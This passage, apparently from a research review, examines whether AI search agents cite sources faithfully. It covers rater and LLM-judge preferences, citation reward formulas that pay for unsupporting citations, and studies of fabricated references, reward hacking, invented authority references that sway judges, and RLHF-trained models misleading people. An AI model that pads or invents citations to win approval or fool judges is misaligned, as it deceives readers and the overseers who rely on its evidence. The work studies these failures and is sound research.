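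Whether an agent used the source it cites also matters when the source contradicts what the model remembers. Suppose an agent writes 15% of its claims from memory and cites a current source for each. If its memory matches current sources on 95% of familiar facts, only 0.75% of its claims about those facts will contradict their sources for this reason (0.15 × 0.05). If its memory matches on only 40% of recently changed facts, 9% of its claims about them will (0.15 × 0.60). Checking whether the sources support the claims would catch these errors if the test included enough recent changes, but a test of familiar facts would miss most of them. Measuring whether the agent used its sources could reveal its reliance on memory before the facts changed.

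Relying more on a cited source does not always make an answer better. When Abbas and colleagues edited passages to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the date and cited the passages, so its citation was faithful even though its answer was absurd. A better response would have reported the passages' date and explained why it was probably wrong. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from memory should leave out the citation or name itself as the source. If it then finds a page that confirms the answer, it could present the page as confirmation, which would give the reader the same evidence without misstating where the answer came from.

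## What human raters and AI judges reward

If the raters who produce preference data favour answers with many links but rarely open the links, they will reward decorative citations as much as faithful ones. Researchers have looked for this by analysing existing votes, and by adding citations to answers at random and measuring how people react.

### Separating citations from everything else

Answers with more citations may win votes because of the citations, because they are longer, or because better models happen to cite more. To separate these explanations, researchers add features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a vote from the difference between two scores. If model 1 and model 2 each write an answer,

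log(P(answer 1 wins) / P(answer 2 wins)) = (*β*₁ − *β*₂) + *γ*(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Here *β* is the overall strength of each model, *x* is a feature such as the number of citations, and *γ* is the weight of that feature in the votes. Researchers usually rescale the difference in *x* so that one unit is one standard deviation. A *γ* of 0.2 then means an answer one unit higher in *x* wins 55% of votes in an otherwise even contest.

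The result depends on which other features the regression includes. Suppose raters care about length, with a coefficient of 0.33, and not about citations. If the differences in length and in citations have a correlation of 0.6, a regression that leaves out length will give citations a coefficient of about 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.20, even though citations had no influence on the raters. Content causes the same problem, because an answer that makes more points needs more sources, and raters may like the extra points. Length is only a rough measure of content, since a long answer can repeat the same points.

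### Votes from the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12,652 votes from a public website. Visitors asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the better one. They could click on the citations. Visitors tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

To test whether support mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claim–citation pairs and compare each claim with the cited page. They then counted the supporting, irrelevant and contradicting pairs in each answer. Answers gained about as much from irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as from supporting ones (0.29), while the coefficient for contradicting citations was not clearly different from zero.

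These coefficients probably overstate how much people like citations. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length in the citation regressions, and answers with more claim–citation pairs of any kind are usually longer. That would inflate both coefficients, but it would not explain why they are so close, which is the more important result. Errors by the judging model could explain it, because mislabelling many supporting pairs as irrelevant would make the two groups look alike. The "irrelevant" group also included subtle cases, such as claims that went slightly beyond the source, which a casual reader could easily miss.

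The absence of a measured penalty for contradictions is weaker evidence. Contradictions are usually the rarest kind of error, so 800 conversations may contain too few to reveal a modest penalty.

Users did respond to which websites an answer cited, slightly favoring answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media and slightly disfavoring those that cited Wikipedia. Readers can often recognize a website from its link, but they have to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

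### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Most raters in such projects are members of the public, but this one recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. For each question, the platform retrieved 30 passages from papers and gave the same passages to both models. It also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points.

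Zhao and colleagues had a language model label the citations in 3,000 of the votes, and their results differ sharply from those for the public:

| Feature of the answer | Public users (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
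| Contradicting citations | Not clearly different from zero | Included in the row above |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a researcher would choose the one that was one unit higher in supporting citations about 54% of the time, and the one that was one unit higher in unsupported citations about 46% of the time. Length is unlikely to explain the penalty for unsupported citations, since longer answers did better and tend to have more citations of every kind. But Zhao and colleagues merged two categories of citation, so the penalty could come mainly from contradictions.

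### More citations or more varied ones

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons with more controls. They included only pairs in which both answers had citations and the rater had chosen a winner. Their regression controlled for answer length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. It also let the effects vary by subject, question type and pair of models.

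They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different sources have a diversity of 2, and four citations to one source have a diversity of 0.

An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). The same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5. The age of the cited papers made no clear difference.

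This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a small positive coefficient for citation count in votes from the same platform, but the two regressions measure different things. If an answer with four citations of four sources gains four more citations of the same sources, its count rises and its diversity stays at 2. If the new citations are to four new sources instead, its diversity rises to 3, and the effects of count and diversity partly cancel. With length, content and diversity held fixed, the extra citations are mostly repeats or additions to points that already had a source, which is close to what the coding scheme for AI answers marks as padding. Researchers appear to dislike padding, but not necessarily thorough sourcing.

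A much smaller dataset, ResearchQA, gave similar results. In 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 points, although the interval for this estimate almost reached zero. More varied citations raised the chance by 11.7 points. Raters also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the citation numbers did not match the reference list, a fault they could spot without opening a source.

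Neither analysis by Hou and colleagues measured whether the cited sources supported the claims. A rater who dislikes surplus citations would penalize an accurate but unnecessary citation as well as a false one. The only evidence that researchers penalize unsupported citations comes from the labels that Zhao and colleagues added to their 3,000 votes.

### Why the public and the researchers differ

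Raters on both platforms could open the sources, so access alone can't explain the difference. Researchers may have opened them more often, or they may have had less need to. SciArena's answers name the author and year in the text, so a specialist may notice from the name alone that a paper is about something else.

The platforms also differed in how models got their sources. On Search Arena, each model ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have come from a search that found better pages. On SciArena, both models worked from the same passages, which removes this advantage. The questions differed too. Search Arena's public users asked for recommendations, creative writing and troubleshooting as well as facts, and citation count made no clear difference to votes on requests for practical guidance.

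Random voting is a less likely explanation. Experts who reviewed 100 Search Arena votes agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, while on SciArena a second researcher agreed with the first 82% of the time. This suggests that the public's votes were noisier, which should push their coefficients towards zero, but their coefficients were larger than the researchers'.

The two groups differ in several ways, and nobody has shown which difference matters most. A direct test would give the same answers to both groups and record who opened which source.

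### Four AI judges without the sources

Hou and colleagues also gave the SciArena comparisons to four language models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge answers. The judges saw both answers but not the sources. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. Asterisks mark effects that were statistically distinguishable from zero.

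| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Diversity of citations | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

All four judges favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. They differed most on the number of citations. Having more citations barely affected whether Gemma and Qwen chose an answer, but made Skywork much less likely to choose it. A developer who replaced one judge with another would therefore reward a different style of citing. Even the best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researchers only 65.1% of the time.

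Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers and left the text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Pairing each title with another source's link lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically clear for only two judges. The swapped links would mislead a reader who clicked on them more than the other changes would, but judges that can't open links responded mainly to whether the references looked right.

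### Random citations and trust

An experiment can add citations at random, while votes show only which features accompany success. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either pages that a search engine had found for the answer or pages taken from other participants' questions. They appeared as numbers, and participants saw a web address only when they hovered over its number.

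The chatbot always wrote its answer before searching, so all the citations were post-hoc, and the experiment measured only the effect of attaching them.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which puts them only 0.13 points above no citations.

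Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but the gain of 0.13 points is too small to show this. With roughly 1,000 ratings in each group and a standard deviation of more than 2 points, the standard error of the gain is about 0.1. The real uncertainty is greater because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

The study's design provides a better argument for their conclusion. Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. On the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same, so they should have had the same effect on trust. If checking alone caused the average gap of 0.27 points, random citations would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points whenever someone checked them. Yet answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55 for trust. Most of the gap between random and relevant citations is therefore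 probably chance variation between the groups. Taken together, the two kinds of citation raised trust by about 0.4 points.

Searching for pages added a short delay before answers with citations appeared. Participants may have taken the delay as a sign of care, which could affect this estimate.

### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may have exposed bad sources, or people may have checked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

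The study compared ratings on the three questions before and after each check. If finding an irrelevant page had lowered a participant's confidence in the chatbot, ratings should have fallen on the following questions, but they did not change significantly. This suggests that checking was mostly a sign of doubt. Checking could still have affected trust in the checked answer itself, since a participant could reject one answer and still trust the next.

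Participants trusted answers with random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Checking may have cancelled the trust added by the citations, but the people who checked had chosen to do so and may have been more sceptical from the start. An experiment could settle this by showing the web addresses openly to a random half of the participants.

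### False references added to wrong answers

LLM judges can also show authority bias, which *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to prefer answers with citations or authoritative references, whether or not they are correct.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated a test of whether a fake reference sways an AI judge. A language model invents a plausible book, with an author, year and page number, and adds it to one of two answers. In one example, it attaches an invented textbook on computational mathematics to the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The judge compares the two answers before and after the reference is added, and the score is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Every change of verdict lowers the score, including random changes and changes against the answer with the fake reference.

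Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, also measured accuracy. They added false claims of authority to wrong answers and showed them to five judges, two of which were reasoning models. The material consisted of four sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers and four sets of answer pairs with a recorded preference. The last column of the table gives the same judges' accuracy on that material with nothing added, which was measured in a separate test in the same paper.

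| Material | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with nothing added, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61% | 47% | 57% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| History | 68% | 51% | 73% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% | 79% |
| Emerton-DPO (preferences) | 66% | 74% | 73% |
| Orca-DPO (preferences) | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Py-DPO (preferences) | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| Truthy-DPO (preferences) | 65% | 64% | 64% |

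False authority lowered the judges' average accuracy by 11 to 17 points on the factual questions. It made almost no difference on three of the preference sets, and on the fourth accuracy rose by 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reference to an expert may have prompted the judges to check more carefully. But the judges had scored 73% on the same set in the separate test, so the 66% baseline may have been low. The drops on the factual questions are too large to explain this way.

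The effect varied widely among judges. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in chemistry fell from 51% to 20%, while GPT-4o's accuracy in history hardly changed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics, where it had been right 94% of the time, but 17 points in history. On one chemistry question, it reached the correct answer, then abandoned it because of the false reference. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that judges defer to authority when unsure. All five judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

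Zhou and colleagues tried to separate bias from ordinary mistakes by counting only the cases that a judge got right before the change. They tested 18 judges, including seven that output a single score, as reward models do, and found substantial biases of various kinds in both those seven and the rest. But because every case starts with a correct verdict, random variation can only make the judge look worse. A control with a harmless edit of similar length would show how much of the drop in accuracy was due to the reference.

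### Training on where citations belong

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. After removing faulty items, they had 2,596 sentence pairs. People chose medical statements most often and also tended to choose sentences with numbers.

The 11 models tested made the same choice as people in 50% to 63% of cases. Compared with people, most models were much more likely to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed", probably because the label is common in their training data. They were less likely to choose sentences with numbers. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed, and 63% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

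Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen option without a separate reward model. Agreement with people on the remaining pairs rose by an average of 5.76% in relative terms. The largest gain, 11.8%, took the smallest model from 50% agreement to about 56%. Two models got slightly worse, but the drops were small enough to be chance.

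These preferences concern where a citation should go, and the annotators never saw a source. A model that learned them perfectly could predict that a statement about a drug dose needs a citation, but not whether a given page supports the dose. Training on this data alone would reward a decorative citation in the right place as much as a faithful one.

### When an unsupported citation pays

Whether an unsupported citation benefits an answer depends on how often raters notice the problem. Let *c* be the probability that a rater notices, *g* the gain if the rater does not, and *l* the loss if the rater does. The citation pays on average if

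(1 − *c*) × *g* > *c* × *l*.

In the trust experiment, citations raised ratings by about 0.4 points, and participants checked about one answer in ten. Even if every check had exposed random citations, each discovery would have had to lower the rating by more than 3.6 points on the ten-point scale to outweigh the gain from unchecked answers. The actual ratings suggest a drop of around 0.2 points. Ordinary readers who rarely check therefore reward unsupported citations. The Search Arena votes suggest the same, although answer length may explain part of that result.

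By contrast, researchers judging scientific answers penalized unsupported citations about as much as they rewarded supporting ones. Excess citations also made them less likely to prefer an answer, even without a check for whether the citations supported its claims.

An LLM judge that can't see the sources can notice only faults visible in the answer, such as a garbled title. With the four judges Hou and colleagues tested, an agent would gain little by citing the same source again but could gain by adding a plausible new one. A false reference is most likely to help a wrong answer when the judge doesn't know the right answer. Judges that receive the source can check whether it supports the claim, with the error rates described earlier.

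Developers can raise *c* without recruiting experts. Hou and colleagues recommend clear instructions on judging citations, tools that show raters the key passages from each source, and access to the cited documents for LLM judges. Raters who see the passage next to the claim don't have to decide whether to open the link.

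## Whether training teaches models to cite for approval

Some developers have trained search agents on people's choices between cited answers, and others have used formulas that score citations directly. Both methods can reward a model for adding unsupported citations, but the evidence that models learn to add them for this reason is much weaker.

### Early agents trained on raters' choices

WebGPT, which Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, searched the web through a text-only browser and saved extracts from the pages it read. The team first trained it to imitate people doing the same task. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question, together with the extracts each cited, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote many answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

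Menick and colleagues at DeepMind took a similar approach in 2022 with GopherCite, which backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters chose between answers and judged whether each was plausible and supported by its quotation.

Both teams showed raters the evidence, but Nakano and colleagues still saw a risk that a more capable model would pick sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Checking whether each source supports its claim would miss this, as it misses selective citing in scientific papers.

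### Two citation rewards

Newer agents often learn from LLM judges instead of human raters. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to write long reports. A judge scores each report against a list of criteria for the question, and the agent receives further rewards for its format, searches and citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the citation reward for an agent of the same size.

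To calculate DR Tulu's citation reward, a program splits the report into claims. For each claim with citations, the judge reads the text of all its cited sources together and gives two grades:

- recall, which is 1 if the sources fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not
- precision, which is 1 if the sources are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not

A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1. Its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 otherwise. The two grades give each claim an F1, and the reward is

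0.6 × average F1 over all claims + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the agent actually retrieved.

The second term is 0 if the report has no citations. DeepRubric keeps the first term but replaces the second with

0.4 × *V* × *M* × (0.7 + 0.1 × *S* + 0.2 × *N*).

Here *V* is the share of cited sources that the agent retrieved, and *M* is the share of cited passages that are long enough to be meaningful. *S* measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report. *N* is the number of different retrieved sources divided by six, capped at 1.

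The table applies both formulas to an answer with one claim that needs a citation. DeepRubric's values are approximate because they depend on where the citation appears.

| Citation for the claim | F1 | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved source that fully supports it | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A retrieved source that partly supports it | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A retrieved source that does not support it | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
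| A source the agent never retrieved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas discourage invented sources, but an agent that finds no support for its claim gets a higher reward for citing an irrelevant page than for citing nothing. Both teams train by comparing eight answers to the same question and making the above-average ones more likely. If the agent finds no support in any of the eight, the citation reward favours the answers with irrelevant citations.

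Each system also has a separate format reward that includes credit for any citation at all. In DeepRubric, the total reward is 50% criteria, 20% format, 20% citations and 10% searching. In the one-claim answer, a supporting citation adds about 0.22 to this total and one that doesn't support the claim adds about 0.10, so an agent can earn almost half as much reward for a citation without finding any evidence.

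### The incentive in a long report

Most reports contain many claims, which changes the incentive. Suppose a report has ten claims that need citations. The agent has full support for eight of them and none for the other two. It has four possible outcomes under DR Tulu's formula:

| What happens to the two claims | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves them without citations | 0.80 | 0.88 |
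| The agent cites retrieved pages that do not support them | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| The agent does the same, and the judge accepts one page as partial support | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| The agent deletes them | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once a report has some valid citations, adding one that doesn't support its claim brings the agent the same reward as leaving the claim uncited if the judge catches it, and a higher reward if a lenient judge accepts it. DeepRubric slightly strengthens the incentive to cite, because a report needs six different sources for the full count bonus.

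Deleting both claims earns the highest citation reward, but the agent may lose more reward on other parts of the score. In DeepRubric, deleting them would add about 0.02 to the total reward. A typical question has seven criteria, so fully meeting one of average weight adds about 0.07. If a claim from memory satisfies a criterion, the agent earns more by keeping it, whether or not it has a source.

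Zhu and colleagues' published instructions for their judge are fairly lenient. "Fully supported" requires only that the source support most of the information in the statement. "Partially supported" allows a small part of the statement to contradict the source. In the earlier example, an agent reports a 60% fall in swift numbers and cites a survey that found 40%. The survey matches the statement on the species, the county and the years, so a judge could reasonably call this partial support. The agent would then score about 0.7 for what the coding scheme classes as a major error.

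The formulas also don't penalize padding. Because the judge reads all the sources for a claim together, a claim with one supporting page and four useless ones can get full marks for both recall and precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang grade each citation separately, so they would give the same claim a citation precision of 20%.

### How to remove the incentive

The simplest change is to give credit for a retrieved source only if it supports the claim. A citation that doesn't support the claim would then earn the same credit as no citation, but the agent would still have no reason to leave it out.

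To give it a reason, the reward has to make an unsupporting citation worse than a missing one. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a proportion *q* of unsupporting citations. If an accepted citation earns *g* and a rejected one costs *l*, adding an unsupporting citation lowers the expected reward only if

*l* > *g* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The penalty needs to be only 0.16 *g* if the judge accepts 14% of unsupporting citations, as the more lenient of the two judges compared earlier did. It would have to exceed 1.5 *g* for GPT-4o, which accepted about 60% of them at least in part in the 2024 comparison. A penalty that large could also discourage good citations that the judge might misread.

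Judging each source separately would also catch padding. But even with these changes, the reward would measure whether a source supports the claim, not whether the model used it, so a post-rationalized citation could still receive the full reward.

### What happened when DR Tulu was trained

Despite these incentives, DR Tulu's citations became much more accurate during training. Shao and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen3-8B to imitate about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, mostly written by GPT-5, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows citation scores on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature.

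| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

An LLM judge produced these scores too, so part of the gain could come from learning what such judges score highly. The benchmark used a different model as its judge, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Shao and colleagues also give an example of reward hacking in which an agent improves its citation scores by copying retrieved text word for word. The sources support the copied claims very well, so this is a fault in the writing rather than decorative citation.

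It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues took a version trained for 650 steps and trained it for another 650, once with the citation reward and once without. The two resulting versions scored almost the same on the scientific benchmark, at 86.4 and 86.7. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a large fall in either would probably have lowered it noticeably.

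The main training run lasted longer and went differently. The team switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving the agent and was slowing training, then switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. In between, the agent still had to satisfy the criteria and could earn the format reward for including any citation. The drop is what one would expect if models stop citing accurately once accuracy is no longer rewarded. However, Shao and colleagues do not report its size, the run had no parallel control, and the search tool repeatedly failed when the team ran out of credit. The agent may also have been leaving out citations rather than adding ones that didn't support its claims.

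A sample answer from the finished agent contains citations that look like padding. When asked how a gene variant causes disease, the agent recommended four kinds of laboratory experiment and attached a citation to each. Most of the citations accompany a general statement about the gene, such as which channel it encodes, and do not bear on whether the experiment would work. One example cannot show how often this happens, but the formula would not discourage it.

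### Rewarding the citation a human chose

A developer can avoid judging whether a source supports a claim by treating the citations in published papers as correct. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed citations from passages in computer science papers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the missing sources. The model searches a database of papers and picks one result. It receives a reward of 1 if the human author cited that paper and 0 otherwise.

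After training on 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the model's search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up only slightly from 84.2%.

The reward treats every human citation as correct. If computer scientists made major citation errors as often as medical authors do, about 8% of the training passages, or 28 of the 350, would teach the model to choose a source that does not support the claim. The model would also get no reward for finding the original study if the author had cited a review, or for finding a different paper with better evidence.

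Choi and colleagues probably removed some of these errors by keeping a passage only if a search using its own words returned the cited paper among the top 20 results. A paper about moths cited in an article on electronics would rarely pass this filter, but a paper on the right topic that doesn't support the claim easily could. The remaining errors would therefore tend to be the kind that decorative citing also produces. Choi and colleagues present the task as a first step and recommend a separate check of whether the cited paper supports the claim.

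### Invented references before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Zain Naboulsi, 2026) tests the reward-hacking explanation most directly. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after the post-training that turns them into assistants. The models had no search tools, so every reference came from memory.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. A third were about well-known sources, a third were about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no valid answer. For the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases to confirm that no matching source existed.

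The main analysis covered three families of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model and versions saved after three stages of post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The second was direct preference optimization, and the third produced the final released model. That made 12 versions in all, and each answered every question with four different prompts:

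- a neutral prompt, with only the question
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- a request for a long answer that did not mention citations

Automated checks looked up each reference in databases, and an LLM judge with web search re-examined the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference, so answers without references counted as not fabricated. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers.

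| Models | Neutral prompt | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations more than doubled the fabrication rate in post-trained models. The rate was 28 points lower when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations, so answer length does not explain the increase.

The fall in the base models' fabrication rate is less meaningful because they rarely cited anything. They gave references in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final models, and mostly stopped giving any when asked for citations. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Adding these models left the post-trained models' increase almost unchanged, but the results no longer show that base models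 in general fabricate less when asked for citations.

Part of the increase arises because the study counts an answer as fabricated if any of its references is invented. If each reference had a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with one reference would count as fabricated 40% of the time, and an answer with three would count 78% of the time. In the larger group, adjusting for the number of references lowered the odds ratio comparing how base and post-trained models responded to the request from 6.8 to 2.3. Citing more references when asked would therefore account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

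### The prediction that failed

Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for rarely cited sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the right reference but could produce a plausible one. Fabrication rose about as much for well-known sources as for rarely cited ones, where it went from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. The odds ratio for an extra rise among rarely cited sources was 1.09 per training stage, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21.

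With the 12 versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With all 15, it had an 83% chance, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction, to 0.93. Fabrication rose more slowly on questions with no valid answer than on the other two groups. Models may respond differently to those questions, or the rate may just have started higher and had less room to rise.

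Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to test whether a careless evaluator would reward the post-trained models. It used four features of each answer: the number of references, whether their format looked right, and whether the author names and journals looked plausible. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs from a family not included in its training. When both answers had the same number of references, this fell to 52% and almost all the pairs were ties, so the higher scores came from the number of references rather than how convincing they looked.

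This shows that a crude reward could favour the models that fabricate more, but not that any real reward did. Half the preference model's training examples came from post-trained models. If those served as the preferred answers, the 86% measures how easy post-trained answers are to recognize. Real raters also vary in how they respond to the number of citations, as the public and researchers did.

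Training may teach models to cite for approval, but Naboulsi considers this unproven. The study observed models at different stages of training but never changed the reward.

### How reliable the fabrication rates are

Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels used to check the automated judge. In a sample of 150 references, the whole procedure agreed with those labels about 72% of the time after weighting. Of 60 references the judge called fabricated, 48 were. Partway through the study, the judge became more likely to call references fabricated, for unknown reasons. A test found no clear sign that this affected some prompts more than others.

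The 73.7% figure reflects a correction Naboulsi made after finding that the databases had wrongly confirmed some references. Under the original procedure, the rate in post-trained models rose from 31.7% to 57.2%. That increase is smaller but still large, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The study also provides little evidence about citations to real sources. It was meant to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the judge never used that category. When models have search tools, they fabricate sources less often, and the larger problem is that they cite pages that do not support their claims. A model that invents references from memory would not necessarily cite irrelevant pages when it can choose from real ones.

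### Learning to convince raters

Earlier work found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback, without training them to mislead, and then asked people to judge their answers under time limits. The models became more persuasive but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming. Some answers defended a wrong conclusion with cherry-picked or invented evidence, which is close to decorative citation.

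Naboulsi discusses two later studies that extend this work beyond human raters. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable rewards. The model then misbehaved in situations unlike those tasks, and 27% of its attempts contained reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader. On most standard tests, it still appeared as well behaved as before. Ren and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes reached correct answers to science problems through invalid shortcuts, and that the rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest.

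These studies make it plausible that rewards could teach models to cite for approval. But Qi and colleagues chose tasks because they were exploitable, and neither later study was about citations.

### Other explanations

Models could cite unsupporting sources for at least three other reasons. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model has learned that looking sourced earns reward | Changing only the reward changes how often the model cites sources that do not support its claims |
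| The model is following an instruction to cite | The problem grows when the prompt demands citations and shrinks when it allows the model to leave them out |
| The model lacks knowledge | Errors concentrate on obscure topics and disappear when the model has the right source |
| The model imitates texts with careless citations | The habit appears before any reward training and changes with the example texts |

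Naboulsi's results fit well with the explanation that the models were following instructions. A model that follows instructions but cannot check its memory will invent references when told to provide two. When told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the models included references in 32% of answers, down from 68%. Even the neutral prompt may have encouraged citations, since the questions were about publications and court cases.

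Lack of knowledge must play some part in fabrication, because a model that remembered every source would not need to invent any. But it cannot explain why the same model fabricates more with one prompt than with another. Fabrication also rose for well-known sources. In the smaller Tülu model, Naboulsi found that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate real references from invented ones. Given a random reference of each kind, it ranked the two correctly 89% of the time. The model's activity therefore contained some information that could have helped it leave out invented references, though this does not mean that the model knew they were false.

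The timing supports imitation as an explanation. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and 17 times as high after preference optimization. If the example answers cite works that the model has not memorized, training on those answers may teach it to write references regardless of what it has memorized. Preference optimization may have strengthened this tendency, since the average number of references per answer rose from 0.85 to 1.36 at that stage, but the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap widely. The odds did not rise further in the last stage, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of agents trained to give correct answers.

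These explanations overlap. Raters reward models for following instructions, and a rater who asks for two references without checking them will favour an answer that supplies two. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Naboulsi builds on, point out that a model will guess when it doesn't know the answer if training doesn't reward it for admitting this. Imitation can also pass on the effects of another model's reward training. DR Tulu learned to cite from examples that GPT-5 wrote, so any habit GPT-5 had acquired through reward training could have reached DR Tulu before its own reward training began. Comparing training stages of one model cannot separate these causes, so a decisive experiment has to change the reward while keeping the example answers the same.

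## A protocol for telling faithful from decorative citation

An evaluator who finds that 17% of an agent's citations fail still doesn't know why. Careless reading, an overloaded context, answering from memory and a learned habit of looking well sourced could all produce that rate. To separate these explanations, the protocol proposed below combines an audit, a test that deletes the evidence for a claim, and an experiment that changes what training rewards. Researchers have tried something close to each part, mostly with small models or short answers.

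### The audit

The audit adapts the method of the medical studies:

1. Draw a random sample of questions of the kind users ask. Include some about facts that changed recently, because these are where a model's memory is most likely to contradict its sources.
2. Run each agent on every question and save the text of every page it retrieves.
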